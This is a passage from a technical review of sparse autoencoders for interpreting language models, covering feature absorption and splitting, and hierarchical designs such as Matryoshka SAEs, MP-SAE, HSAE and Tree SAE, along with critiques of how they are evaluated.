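The basic geometry is well supported, since vectors estimated from some members of a WordNet category can be used to identify other members, and related categories have similar vectors. The exact right angle is a weaker finding, because it depends on whitening and partly on shared words, and it disappears for mathematical concepts that have separate texts. Co-occurrence is the simplest explanation for the word vectors, but nobody has shown that it causes the geometry in a large language model.

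The linear maps are the best evidence that models use information about parent concepts, at least in some models and domains. None of these experiments shows that a model relies on the right angle itself. The pattern could still help researchers, and some SAE designs build on it. If the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" both contain the vector for "animal", they overlap strongly. Park and colleagues warn that the three concepts may therefore be hard to tell apart with a method that looks for a separate direction for each. They suggest looking for "animal" and for the refinements that distinguish birds and mammals from other animals.

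## Why a flat dictionary misrepresents nested concepts

An ordinary SAE has a flat dictionary, so nothing in its design marks one latent as more general than another. Training also pushes it to activate few latents at once, and a general latent is often redundant when a more specific one is active. For example, if a latent for elephants is active, the passage must be about an animal.

Suppose 5% of passages mention elephants and 15% mention other animals. The language model represents "animal" and "elephant" as perpendicular directions a and e, each of length 1. An elephant passage has the activation a + e, and a passage about another animal has the activation a. An SAE could learn one latent for each direction. It could instead learn an "elephant" latent with the decoder vector a + e, and an "animal" latent whose encoder subtracts the projection onto e from the projection onto a. This "animal"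 latent has the value 1 for other animals and 1 − 1 = 0 for elephants.

| Passages | Share | Active latents, separate directions | Active latents, "elephant" includes "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Other animals | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. Training favors the second because it needs fewer active latents, even though its "animal" latent doesn't activate on a quarter of the animal passages. This is called feature absorption, where a general latent doesn't activate on cases that a more specific latent represents instead.

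Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the change can happen gradually. If the "elephant" latent takes on a share δ of the animal direction, and the "animal" latent weakens on elephants by the same share, the reconstruction stays perfect and the average total activation is 0.25 − 0.05δ. Every small step therefore lowers the sparsity penalty. The proof assumes that the "elephant" decoder vector can grow longer. If its length must stay at 1, the latent needs a value of √2, or about 1.41, on elephant passages when δ = 1, but the average still falls from 0.25 to 0.22.

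The usual checks are unlikely to reveal the gap. A language model would label the "animal" latent "animals", and only 5 in 85 of the passages where the latent is inactive mention elephants. About three of the 100 passages in the usual test would therefore contradict the label, so the label would score 0.97. Activation coverage does worse, because the "animal" latent is never active when the "elephant" latent is, and the test therefore misses their parent-child relation.

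In simulations with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature, and the two unrelated features were unaffected. Partial absorption occurred even without strict nesting, as the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both features when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

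### The first-letter experiments

To measure absorption in a real model, researchers need a general concept whose instances they know. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", had it complete the same sentence for a new word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They then searched the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent that best matched each probe.

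No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. Latents in the sparsest SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in the least sparse SAEs detected more words but had more false positives.

One latent in layer 3 seems to represent "starts with S", but it is inactive on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as the first latent's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, so the model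 was using the "starts with S" information that the latent carried.

The absorption rate measures how often this happens. For each letter, the researchers find the one or more main latents, then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of them. A word counts as absorbed if removing one latent hurts the model's answer much more than removing any other, and that latent's decoder vector points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorption or the main latent is weakened but still active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

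Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Llama and Qwen models, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect of size with a broader measure that includes partial absorption. It compared seven types of SAE with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse with size for every type, though only slightly for one with a nested dictionary, while automated interpretability scores generally rose. A larger dictionary can therefore have better labels on average even though its general latents are less reliable.

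The rates can be high. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token. This figure comes from the *SAEBench* tests, so it may not be comparable with the original rates.

First letters may also be an unusually bad case. A word's spelling always determines its first letter, and many common words have their own latent, so there are many opportunities for absorption. Cao still used the same task in 2026, and much less is known about how often latents for concepts such as "animal" have gaps. Bussmann and colleagues give one example that doesn't involve spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "girl" and female names. The corresponding latent in an SAE with 1,000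 latents was not active on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents.

### Splitting and composition

In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace it completely as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. In the elephant example, replacing "animal" with a separate latent for each species would also lower the average to 0.20, if each passage mentions only one species.

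Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by checking whether a classifier improves substantially when it can use one more latent. For the letter L, a second latent helped a lot, because one latent responded to capital L and the other to lowercase l. They don't think this is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and together cover the concept. A concept that splits into dozens of latents is harder to manage, because someone has to find them all.

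Feature composition merges concepts that are not nested. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. An SAE with six latents can represent a red triangle by activating two of them, "red" and "triangle". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "red triangle", and activate only one at a time. Its activations are sparser, but it has no latent for "red".

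### Do SAEs find one true set of units?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. Uniqueness was already in doubt because two SAEs trained on the same activations can share fewer than half their latents.

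Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs are complete by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and now counts it twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve it. In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents fell below this threshold when compared with an SAE half the size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstruction was considerably worse where that phrase occurred.

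Many of the other latents were finer versions of latents in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several at once, as "red triangle" would resemble both "red" and "triangle". To test whether such latents could be divided, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each vector. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

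These results are good evidence that many latents are combinations, but weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the wrong answers in the labelling test were random latents, which are easy to rule out. The meta-SAE is itself an SAE with a sparsity constraint, so its latents may be combinations too.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for a given task, and leave open whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. But there is a theoretical reason to doubt that a larger SAE alone would help find canonical units. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that splitting can continue after the SAE has found the model's features, until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent.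 This happens because, as in the elephant example, one latent with a value of 1.41 incurs a smaller penalty than two with a value of 1. The result assumes a penalty on the size of the activations and an encoder that always finds the best code.

### When the parent replaces the children

In the first-letter experiments, "absorption" means that a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for almost the opposite outcome, in which one parent latent replaces all of its children. For example, a latent for "fruit" remains and those for "apple" and "pear" disappear.

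Zhang and colleagues represent each child as the parent's direction v plus a part of its own, with length α and at right angles to everything else. If k children are present, the activation is kv plus the k individual parts. The SAE pays a cost λ for each active latent, plus the squared reconstruction error. It has two options:

- Use one latent for each child. The reconstruction is exact, and the cost is λk.
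- Use a single latent for the parent, with the value k. This loses every child's individual part, so the cost is α²k + λ.

The parent latent is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which means

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For example, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4:

| Children present | Threshold for λ | Cost of child latents | Cost of parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 2.00 | 1.65 |

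Separate latents give a lower loss when two children are present, because λ is below the threshold, but with five children λ is above it and the parent latent gives a lower loss. If only one child is present, the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because it adds an error without reducing the number of active latents. The result therefore doesn't apply to the elephant example, where each passage mentions one animal. It also covers only two extreme dictionaries, one with just the parent latent and one that is fully split, with v included in each child latent. Neither contains both the parent and its children.

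In simulations, the formula predicted the point at which parent coding became preferable with an error of at most 5.3% across all 30 settings. This is a weak test, because the simulation compared the same two options as the formula, using random inputs and no trained SAE. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs, the predicted transition was within one step of the sparsity setting where it actually occurred in 12 of 16 cases. The other four all had 16 possible children, and their dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's individual parts.

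Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on public SAEs for Pythia-160m, using families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they measured how well the SAE's decoder vectors matched the family's shared direction and subtracted the average match for the individual children. This gap should be larger for families with a low threshold. With family size held constant, the rank correlation between threshold and gap was −0.681 in layer 6 and −0.933 in layer 11 for the 50 families used to develop the measure. On new families, it was −0.605 and −0.914. None of 500 random regroupings of the children gave a result this strong (p = 0.002).

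The replication on new families is reassuring because the measure was not the one originally planned. The preregistered measure, based on whether a family's words shared the same most active latent, had to reach a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to family size. The new measure also defines the shared direction differently in each layer, and layer 6's definition did no better than random groups when applied in layer 11.

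The WordNet result supports the formula only indirectly. With family size held constant, the threshold depends only on how much the children differ, so the correlations show that the SAE's vectors match the shared direction relatively better in families whose members are more alike. They do not locate a transition at a particular λ, since these SAEs fix the number of active latents instead of using λ. Adding a parent's direction to the model's activations also changed its output by exactly as much as adding a child's, so the experiment does not show that the parent's direction has an effect of its own.

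### Is splitting a defect or evidence of nesting?

Bussmann and colleagues regard splitting, absorption and composition as artifacts of the SAE's training objective. The model may use a general concept such as "punctuation mark" even though the SAE has latents only for commas, periods and question marks. The general direction remains a component of each specific decoder vector, but the list of labels doesn't show it. Their nested design reduces the problem with slightly worse reconstruction, which suggests that the problem is not inherent in the model.

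Splitting can also be evidence that the concepts are nested in the activations. In simulations by Chanin and colleagues, absorption affected only nested features. Where it occurred, the specific latent's decoder vector contained the general direction, while the general latent's encoder excluded the specific one. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this mismatch to recover hierarchies. However, a shared component is not enough to establish a tree. "Red triangle" shares one component with "red circle" and another with "blue triangle", so it could go equally well under "red" or "triangle".

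Dorrell's analysis shows how both views can be right. It proves that an optimal flat dictionary cannot contain a latent that is active only when another latent is active, unless the two point in the same direction. Because every labrador is a dog, "labrador" and "dog" cannot both be separate latents with their natural meanings. Training must either split "dog" into breeds or narrow it to "dogs other than labradors". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "everything else".

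Dorrell tested this constraint on about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations on the kind of text it was trained on. Violations did appear on code and on French and German text, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words in English was active on so much of the French text that it became the parent of a grammatical latent. The theory covers an idealised SAE with a penalty on the size of the activations, and the constraint is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary.

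A flat SAE would therefore break up a hierarchy even if the model represented it perfectly, so the lack of a "dog" latent is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. A split does not prove that the model uses the general concept either, because a large enough dictionary will divide almost anything. Settling the question requires a test that does not depend on how the dictionary divides concepts, such as the probe that identified the "starts with S" direction inside the latent for "short".

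## Sparse autoencoders that learn a tree of features

Several groups have tried to keep general latents intact by building a hierarchy into the SAE. Some designs only encourage certain latents to be more general than others, so people have to work out which ones belong together. Others give the more specific latents a parent, and train or force parent and child to be active together.

### Nested dictionaries

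A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in order and requires the first ones to work without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ and train the SAE to minimise

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from only the first mᵢ latents. The last term is the ordinary reconstruction error.

In the example where 5% of passages mention elephants and 15% mention other animals, suppose the first reconstruction can use only one latent. If that latent responds to animals but skips elephants, it leaves the whole elephant activation, a + e, unexplained. The error is 2 on 5% of passages, or 0.10 on average. A latent that is active on every animal leaves only e unexplained on those passages, for an average error of 0.05. Skipping elephants still reduces the average number of active latents by 0.05, but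 it now adds 0.05 to the average error. If the loss adds λ for each active latent, the complete "animal" latent gives the lower loss whenever λ is below 1.

However, the first latent may not match "animal" exactly. The single direction that best reconstructs all the animal passages lies about 17° from a, tilted towards e. Zhang and colleagues therefore have to assume that the first latent points along the parent's direction when they analyse nested training. Under that assumption, they find that specific latents drop out at a lower λ than in a flat SAE. The parent is already active, so a child's latent adds only the child's own part, of length α. This reduces the error by α² but adds a penalty of λ, so it lowers the loss only if λ is below α². With α = 0.5, λ = 0.4 and two children present, a flat SAE has a lower loss when it activates a latent for each child, whereas the nested SAE activates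 only the parent's latent.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest of which had 2,048. About 40 latents were active per token.

| Measure | Matryoshka SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

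The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. Its automated interpretability scores were similar, and it was better at isolating single concepts. In the small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE had a latent for female words that stayed active on "Lily" and "Sue", even though those names had their own latents. But on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers can list the relevant features in advance, the design did no better than the others.

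The nested loss does not specify which latent is the child of which, so Bussmann and colleagues drew the trees after training. They linked two latents from dictionaries of different sizes if their activations were similar enough on the tokens where the more specific one was active. Some latents qualified for several parents, but the drawings show only the best match. Bussmann and colleagues warn against treating these trees as a full picture of the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another run or at another sparsity level.

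### Picking latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder calculates all its latents at once from the same activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. The resulting MP-SAE works as follows:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, r = x.
2. Multiply r by every decoder vector, and select the latent j with the largest product dⱼ · r.
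3. Give that latent the value zⱼ = dⱼ · r, and subtract zⱼdⱼ from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, or until little of the residual is left.

If the decoder vectors have length 1, removing a direction leaves a residual at right angles to it, because dⱼ · (r − zⱼdⱼ) = zⱼ − zⱼ = 0. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), the refinement that distinguishes birds is (0, 1), and the activation is (2, 1). The algorithm first selects "animal" with the value 2, which leaves (0, 1), and then selects the bird refinement with the value 1. This suits the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which a refinement is at right angles to its parent. Siblings can have similar directions, as long as they rarely occur on the same input.

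Costa and colleagues compared designs on artificial data with 20 concepts, 11 of them at the top level, of which three had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents. Matryoshka SAEs avoided this in some runs, but gave siblings directions that pointed away from each other when the directions should have been unrelated. The MP-SAE recovered the true directions when the similarity between siblings was 0 or 0.3, partly recovered them at 0.6, and did worse at 0.9. The test favours the MP-SAE because parents and children in the data are at right angles, which is an assumption of the method. On four vision models, the MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than the other designs with the same number of active latents.

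Cao later found that MP-SAEs trained on GPT-2 gave the best reconstructions but had more absorption and splitting than an ordinary SAE, and were harder to interpret. This may be because the algorithm first selects the latent with the largest dot product with the activation. Suppose the dictionary contains "animal" at (1, 0), a refinement for elephants at (0, 1), and a combined "elephant" latent at (0.71, 0.71). An elephant passage has the activation (1, 1). Its dot product with the combined latent is 1.41, compared with 1 for each of the others, so the algorithm selects the combined latent first. That latent accounts for the whole activation, so "animal" is not used.

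*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for hierarchies in SAEs trained on image models by linking latents that tend to be active together. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the MP-SAE produced no links. This way of finding parents relies on similar latents being active on the same input, which the MP-SAE's training discourages. Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on only one language model, a small one trained on children's stories, and measured reconstruction and overlap between latents rather than hierarchy.

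### A small dictionary for each general latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, by Muchane and colleagues, attaches a separate small SAE to every general latent. For an activation x, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ [zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)]

where the sum runs over the 32 most active general latents. The first part, zⱼdⱼ, is the general latent's own contribution. For the second part, the matrix Vⱼ compresses the activation to four or eight numbers, a small SAE with 16 or 64 latents keeps only its strongest one, and Uⱼ converts the result back to full size. If the "dog" latent is active, for example, its small SAE can add the direction for one breed.

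A small SAE runs only when its general latent is active, so a child can never be active without its parent. This also saves computation, because on any given token most of the small SAEs don't run. The rule is older than SAEs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) traces this kind of parent-child structure to work by Jenatton and colleagues on sparse coding.

The general latents could end up as switches for the small SAEs, with no useful content of their own. To prevent this, the loss adds 0.1 times the error of the general latents' reconstruction to the error of the full reconstruction. Two smaller penalties encourage sparsity and discourage duplicate general latents.

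Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a flat SAE, had less absorption, and represented translations more consistently. To measure consistency, they listed the eight most active latents on the last token of an English sentence and did the same for its French translation. On average, 8.4 of the 16 entries appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for the flat SAE.

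Part of the improvement in reconstruction comes from using more vectors. Each of the 32 active general latents can add one specific latent, for a total of up to 64, while the flat SAE uses 32.

The evidence that the tree is meaningful consists of examples. One general latent responds to marriage, and its children include latents for divorce, engagement and the word "marriage". Another responds to the San Francisco Bay Area and has a child for Stanford. These groupings are sensible, but the tree organises latents by theme as much as by category, since divorce, for example, is related to marriage but is not a kind of marriage.

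Grandien and colleagues trained the same design on image models and obtained a much worse tree. They measured how specific a latent is by the average similarity between the images that activate it, weighted toward stronger activations. A latent for owls should score higher than one for animals. The latents in this tree scored about the same as random sets of images, and children were almost never more specific than their parents. Muchane and colleagues designed the method for language models, so it may work better there. But the result shows that a tree can be meaningless even if its children activate only when their parents do.

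### Four dictionaries tied together

The Hierarchical SAE (HSAE) learns during training which latents belong together. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four JumpReLU SAEs side by side on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE rebuilds the whole activation with about 50 active latents. The latents of the smallest SAE form the top level of the tree, and a latent at any other level can have one parent in the next smaller SAE.

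In the designs that add a refinement to a general latent, parent and child together describe the input. In an HSAE they are alternative descriptions of it, one coarse and one fine. The fine description should therefore add up to the coarse one, and the tying loss measures how far it falls short:

‖fₚ(x) − Σ f꜀(x)‖²

Here fₚ(x) is the parent's contribution to its own reconstruction (its activation value times its decoder vector), and the sum adds up its children's contributions to their own reconstruction. Suppose a parent for time contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction of the token "today", and its only active child contributes (1.8, 0.6). The loss is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If the parent were inactive on this token, the loss would be 1.8² + 0.6² = 3.60. Training therefore pushes parents to be active when their children are. Luo and colleagues give this loss a weight of 0.01, because a much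 larger weight made the reconstructions worse.

Each time the SAE computes a reconstruction, it also picks about 5% of the latents at random and replaces each one's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions. The reconstruction gets worse if a parent and its children are not interchangeable.

Training alternates between adjusting the weights and updating the tree. After every 5,000 steps, each latent is matched to the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder vector, which becomes its parent, except that the 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Luo and colleagues set this percentage in advance, so it isn't evidence that a fifth of the model's features are independent of any hierarchy.

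The trees they show look sensible. A latent for references to time has one child for days and another for longer periods. The "days" latent has children for words such as "today", the word "day", and parts of the day. Luo and colleagues caution that such labels oversimplify what the latents respond to.

To measure the tree's consistency, they predict that a parent will be active whenever at least one of its children is, and count how many parents differ from this prediction. The table shows the mismatch for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

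| Version | Parent-child mismatch |
|---|---|
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |
| No random swapping | 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Every latent must have a parent | 24.0 |
| Tree fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| No tying loss | 29.7 |
| Separate SAEs, linked after training | 36.1 |

The tying loss makes the biggest difference, while random swapping adds little. For the last row, Luo and colleagues trained four ordinary SAEs of the same sizes and assigned parents with the same similarity rule. Parents in that tree were active 66% of the time when their child was, compared with 77% in the HSAE. The HSAE also had a lower mismatch in two other layers of Gemma and in one layer of Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba. In Qwen, though, parents were active only 35% of the time when their child was, compared with 31% for the separate SAEs, so a specific latent was usually active without the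 general one that is supposed to include it.

The HSAE is about as good as separate SAEs on standard benchmarks. Higher is better in every row:

| Benchmark | HSAE, 2,048 latents | Separate SAE, 2,048 | HSAE, 16,384 latents | Separate SAE, 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.612 | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Sparse probing | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.855 |
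| Automated interpretability | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.869 | 0.861 |
| Separating attributes (RAVEL) | 0.521 | 0.539 | 0.654 | 0.661 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.272 | 0.245 | 0.324 | 0.338 |

The HSAE improves most clearly on absorption, and the gain grows with dictionary size. It does slightly worse on RAVEL, which tests whether latents separate different attributes of the same thing. It also does worse at removing misleading correlations at every size except the smallest, but Chanin found that a perfect SAE could rank below imperfect ones on this benchmark. The differences in automated interpretability are all smaller than 0.016, the threshold Chanin calculated for a meaningful difference between single scores.

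### Why activation coverage gives false parents

Activation coverage is the share of a child feature's activations during which a candidate parent is also active. It is the usual measure for finding parents in a dictionary with no built-in tree.

Cao shows two ways in which unrelated latents can get a high score. One occurs when a latent is active very often. In one of Cao's SAEs, a latent with no recognisable meaning is active on 20% of tokens, and its decoder vector lies close to the direction along which the activations vary most. Most of the less frequent latents that Cao could interpret had perfect coverage with it.

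The other involves weak activations. A latent for time is strongly active on words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Coverage gives it three children, two of which respond to more specific expressions of time. The third is active on "Republican" and "Democrat". It is included because the time latent is also weakly active on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero.

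Cao therefore adds a reconstruction condition, which requires the parent's direction to contribute to the child's concept. To find that concept's direction, d*, Cao trains a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child is active from all others. The score is

min(d* · d꜀, d* · dₚ)

where d꜀ and dₚ are the decoder vectors of the child and the parent. It is high only if both vectors point towards the child's concept. For example, if the direction for "Monday" is (0.6, 0.8), the parent "time" is (1, 0) and the child's decoder vector is (0, 1), the two products are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.6. If the direction for "Republican" is at right angles to "time", the score for that pair is 0, however well the child's own vector fits.

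The reconstruction condition isn't sufficient either. A latent that responds to prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" is closer to the "Monday" direction than the time latent is, but it is no more general than "Monday". The coverage condition can rule it out as a parent, because a latent for prefixes won't be active on every mention of the weekday.

### How Tree SAE enforces both conditions

Cao's Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four levels. It guarantees full coverage with a gate that sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The gate applies at every level, so a latent can be active only if all its ancestors are active.

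To meet the reconstruction condition, Tree SAE relies on the same kind of loss as a Matryoshka SAE: the top level must rebuild the activation alone, then the first two levels together, and so on. Cao analyses what this does to a single child concept. Let P be the similarity between the parent's vector and the concept's true direction, and C the similarity for the child's vector. If parent and child are nearly at right angles to each other, the lowest possible errors are roughly

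flat loss: 1 − P² − C²

nested loss: 2 − 2P² − C²

| Case | P | C | Flat loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated to the concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child contribute equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent matches the concept exactly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flat loss is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't prevent an unrelated parent. The nested loss penalises an unrelated parent, but it is lowest when the parent learns the child's concept, leaving the child with nothing to add. A parent with several children can't match all of them, which probably pushes it towards what they have in common. Cao's analysis doesn't cover that case because it considers one concept at a time.

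Because of gating, a child whose parent is rarely active gets little training and may stop activating altogether. Tree SAE therefore periodically moves children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. For each potential parent, it adds up the training loss on the tokens where that parent is active and divides the total by the parent's number of children. It distributes the children so that the smallest of these shares is as large as possible. If two parents have totals of 90 and 30 and there are four children, the first gets three and the second gets one, so each child's share is 30.

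This procedure assigns each inactive child to the first parent with room for it, regardless of meaning. The child then learns whatever helps to reconstruct the activations on which that parent is active. An HSAE instead assigns latents to parents that already resemble them. Halfway through training, Tree SAE also frees any remaining inactive children from their parents so that they can activate on any token.

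Cao trained the SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2, with 24,576 latents and between 32 and 80 active per token. To compare the trees, Cao sampled 100 parents from each SAE and trained a probe for each of their children. A parent-child pair passed if both latents' decoder vectors were among the five in the dictionary closest in direction to the probe. Tree SAEs had a much higher share of passing pairs than Matryoshka SAEs, MP-SAEs or ordinary Top-k SAEs. Cao had to find the pairs in those other three types by coverage. Searching the Tree SAEs by coverage worked almost as well as using their built-in links, so the advantage comes mostly from the latents themselves.

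On absorption and splitting, Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs, and both were much better than the ordinary SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than either. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they respond to different cases. Among the other sizes, Tree SAEs had an advantage over Matryoshka SAEs at about 6,000 latents, but most of it disappeared at about 49,000.

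Cao lists the high number of dead latents, which never activate, as a limitation of the design. In one four-level SAE, moving inactive children left nearly no dead latents at any level, whereas 8% of the third level stayed dead without it. But that SAE also had an extra loss at every level to revive dead latents. The SAEs in the main comparison had this loss only at the top level, because that improved reconstruction, though it left more latents dead. Cao suggests that a softer gate might solve the problem. Some of the built-in pairs also still fail the reconstruction condition, and Cao proposes finding a better way to include that condition in training.

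### Is the tree found or imposed?

Some scores for these trees measure only whether training worked. The gate in a Tree SAE guarantees perfect coverage, even if the activations are random noise. The same is true of the design by Muchane and colleagues. The HSAE has no gate, but its tying loss penalises parents and children that are not active together. Its mismatch of 21.3, compared with 36.1 for separate SAEs, shows that this training worked but is weak evidence that the language model has such a hierarchy.

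The designers also determine much of the tree's shape. Each dictionary in the HSAE is twice as large as the one above it, and 80% of its latents get a parent, so parents have 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 children on average. Many parents must therefore have only one child or none. An only child may well be a near-copy of its parent, since Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs repeat many latents of smaller ones. Two copies of a "Monday" latent would have high coverage and low mismatch, but neither would be more general than the other.

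The separate SAEs provide better evidence that part of the structure comes from the model, because nothing in their training encouraged a hierarchy. When a child was active, its parent was active 66% of the time. With about 50 of 2,048 latents active, a randomly chosen top-level latent would be active about 2.4% of the time. However, Luo and colleagues chose each parent because its encoder vector was similar to the child's, and latents with similar encoders tend to be active on the same tokens. Dictionaries of different sizes therefore contain related latents, but these could be general and specific versions of a concept or just copies.

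Luo and colleagues checked whether the links make sense by having a language model, Qwen3-Max, judge 5,000 pairs from the HSAE. For each pair, it used passages that activate the two latents to judge whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. It accepted significantly more pairs from the HSAE than from the separate SAEs. This result is more informative than the mismatch, because the HSAE's training did not involve the judge. But the test did not require identifying which latent was the parent, so the judge could accept a pair whose parent and child were reversed in the tree. It may also accept pairs that only share a topic, and Luo and colleagues don't report how often it accepted randomly matched latents.

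They give two more observations to support the tree. Activations that trigger siblings lie closer together than those that trigger unrelated latents, but this is expected if latents are assigned to a parent because their encoders resemble the parent's. Top-level latents with several children also have automated interpretability scores about 2.5% higher than those with one child. The assignment rule doesn't explain this difference as easily, but the scores measure how easy the latents are to label, not whether the links are correct.

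Three controls would help separate structure in the model from structure the method imposes. The first is to shuffle the links between the same latents and give the shuffled tree to the same judge. The second is to train the SAE with random, frozen components, as Korznikov and colleagues did with flat SAEs. The third is to train it on an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did. Luo and colleagues report none of these. Muchane and colleagues compare their design with a flat SAE, and Cao compares Tree SAE with three other designs, but these comparisons don't replace the controls. Bussmann and colleagues and Costa and colleagues tested whether their methods recover a known tree from artificial data, but not whether the methods also produce a tree from data without a hierarchy.

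Grandien and colleagues come closest to a neutral test, since they applied the same measurements to six designs, using random selections of latents and links as a baseline. They did not test the HSAE or Tree SAE. For the five designs without built-in links, they treated one latent as the parent of another if it was usually active when the other was. An ordinary Top-k SAE trained on CLIP already contained a reasonable hierarchy. About a third of its latents belonged to the hierarchy, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar to each other. This is evidence that an SAE can learn some hierarchical structure without being trained to do so.

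The hierarchies were mostly shallow. Only a variant of the Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size regularly went beyond two levels. It has to rebuild each activation from its few strongest latents, then from a larger number, and so on. The version by Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption, but its latents were mostly general, and parents were hardly more general than their children.

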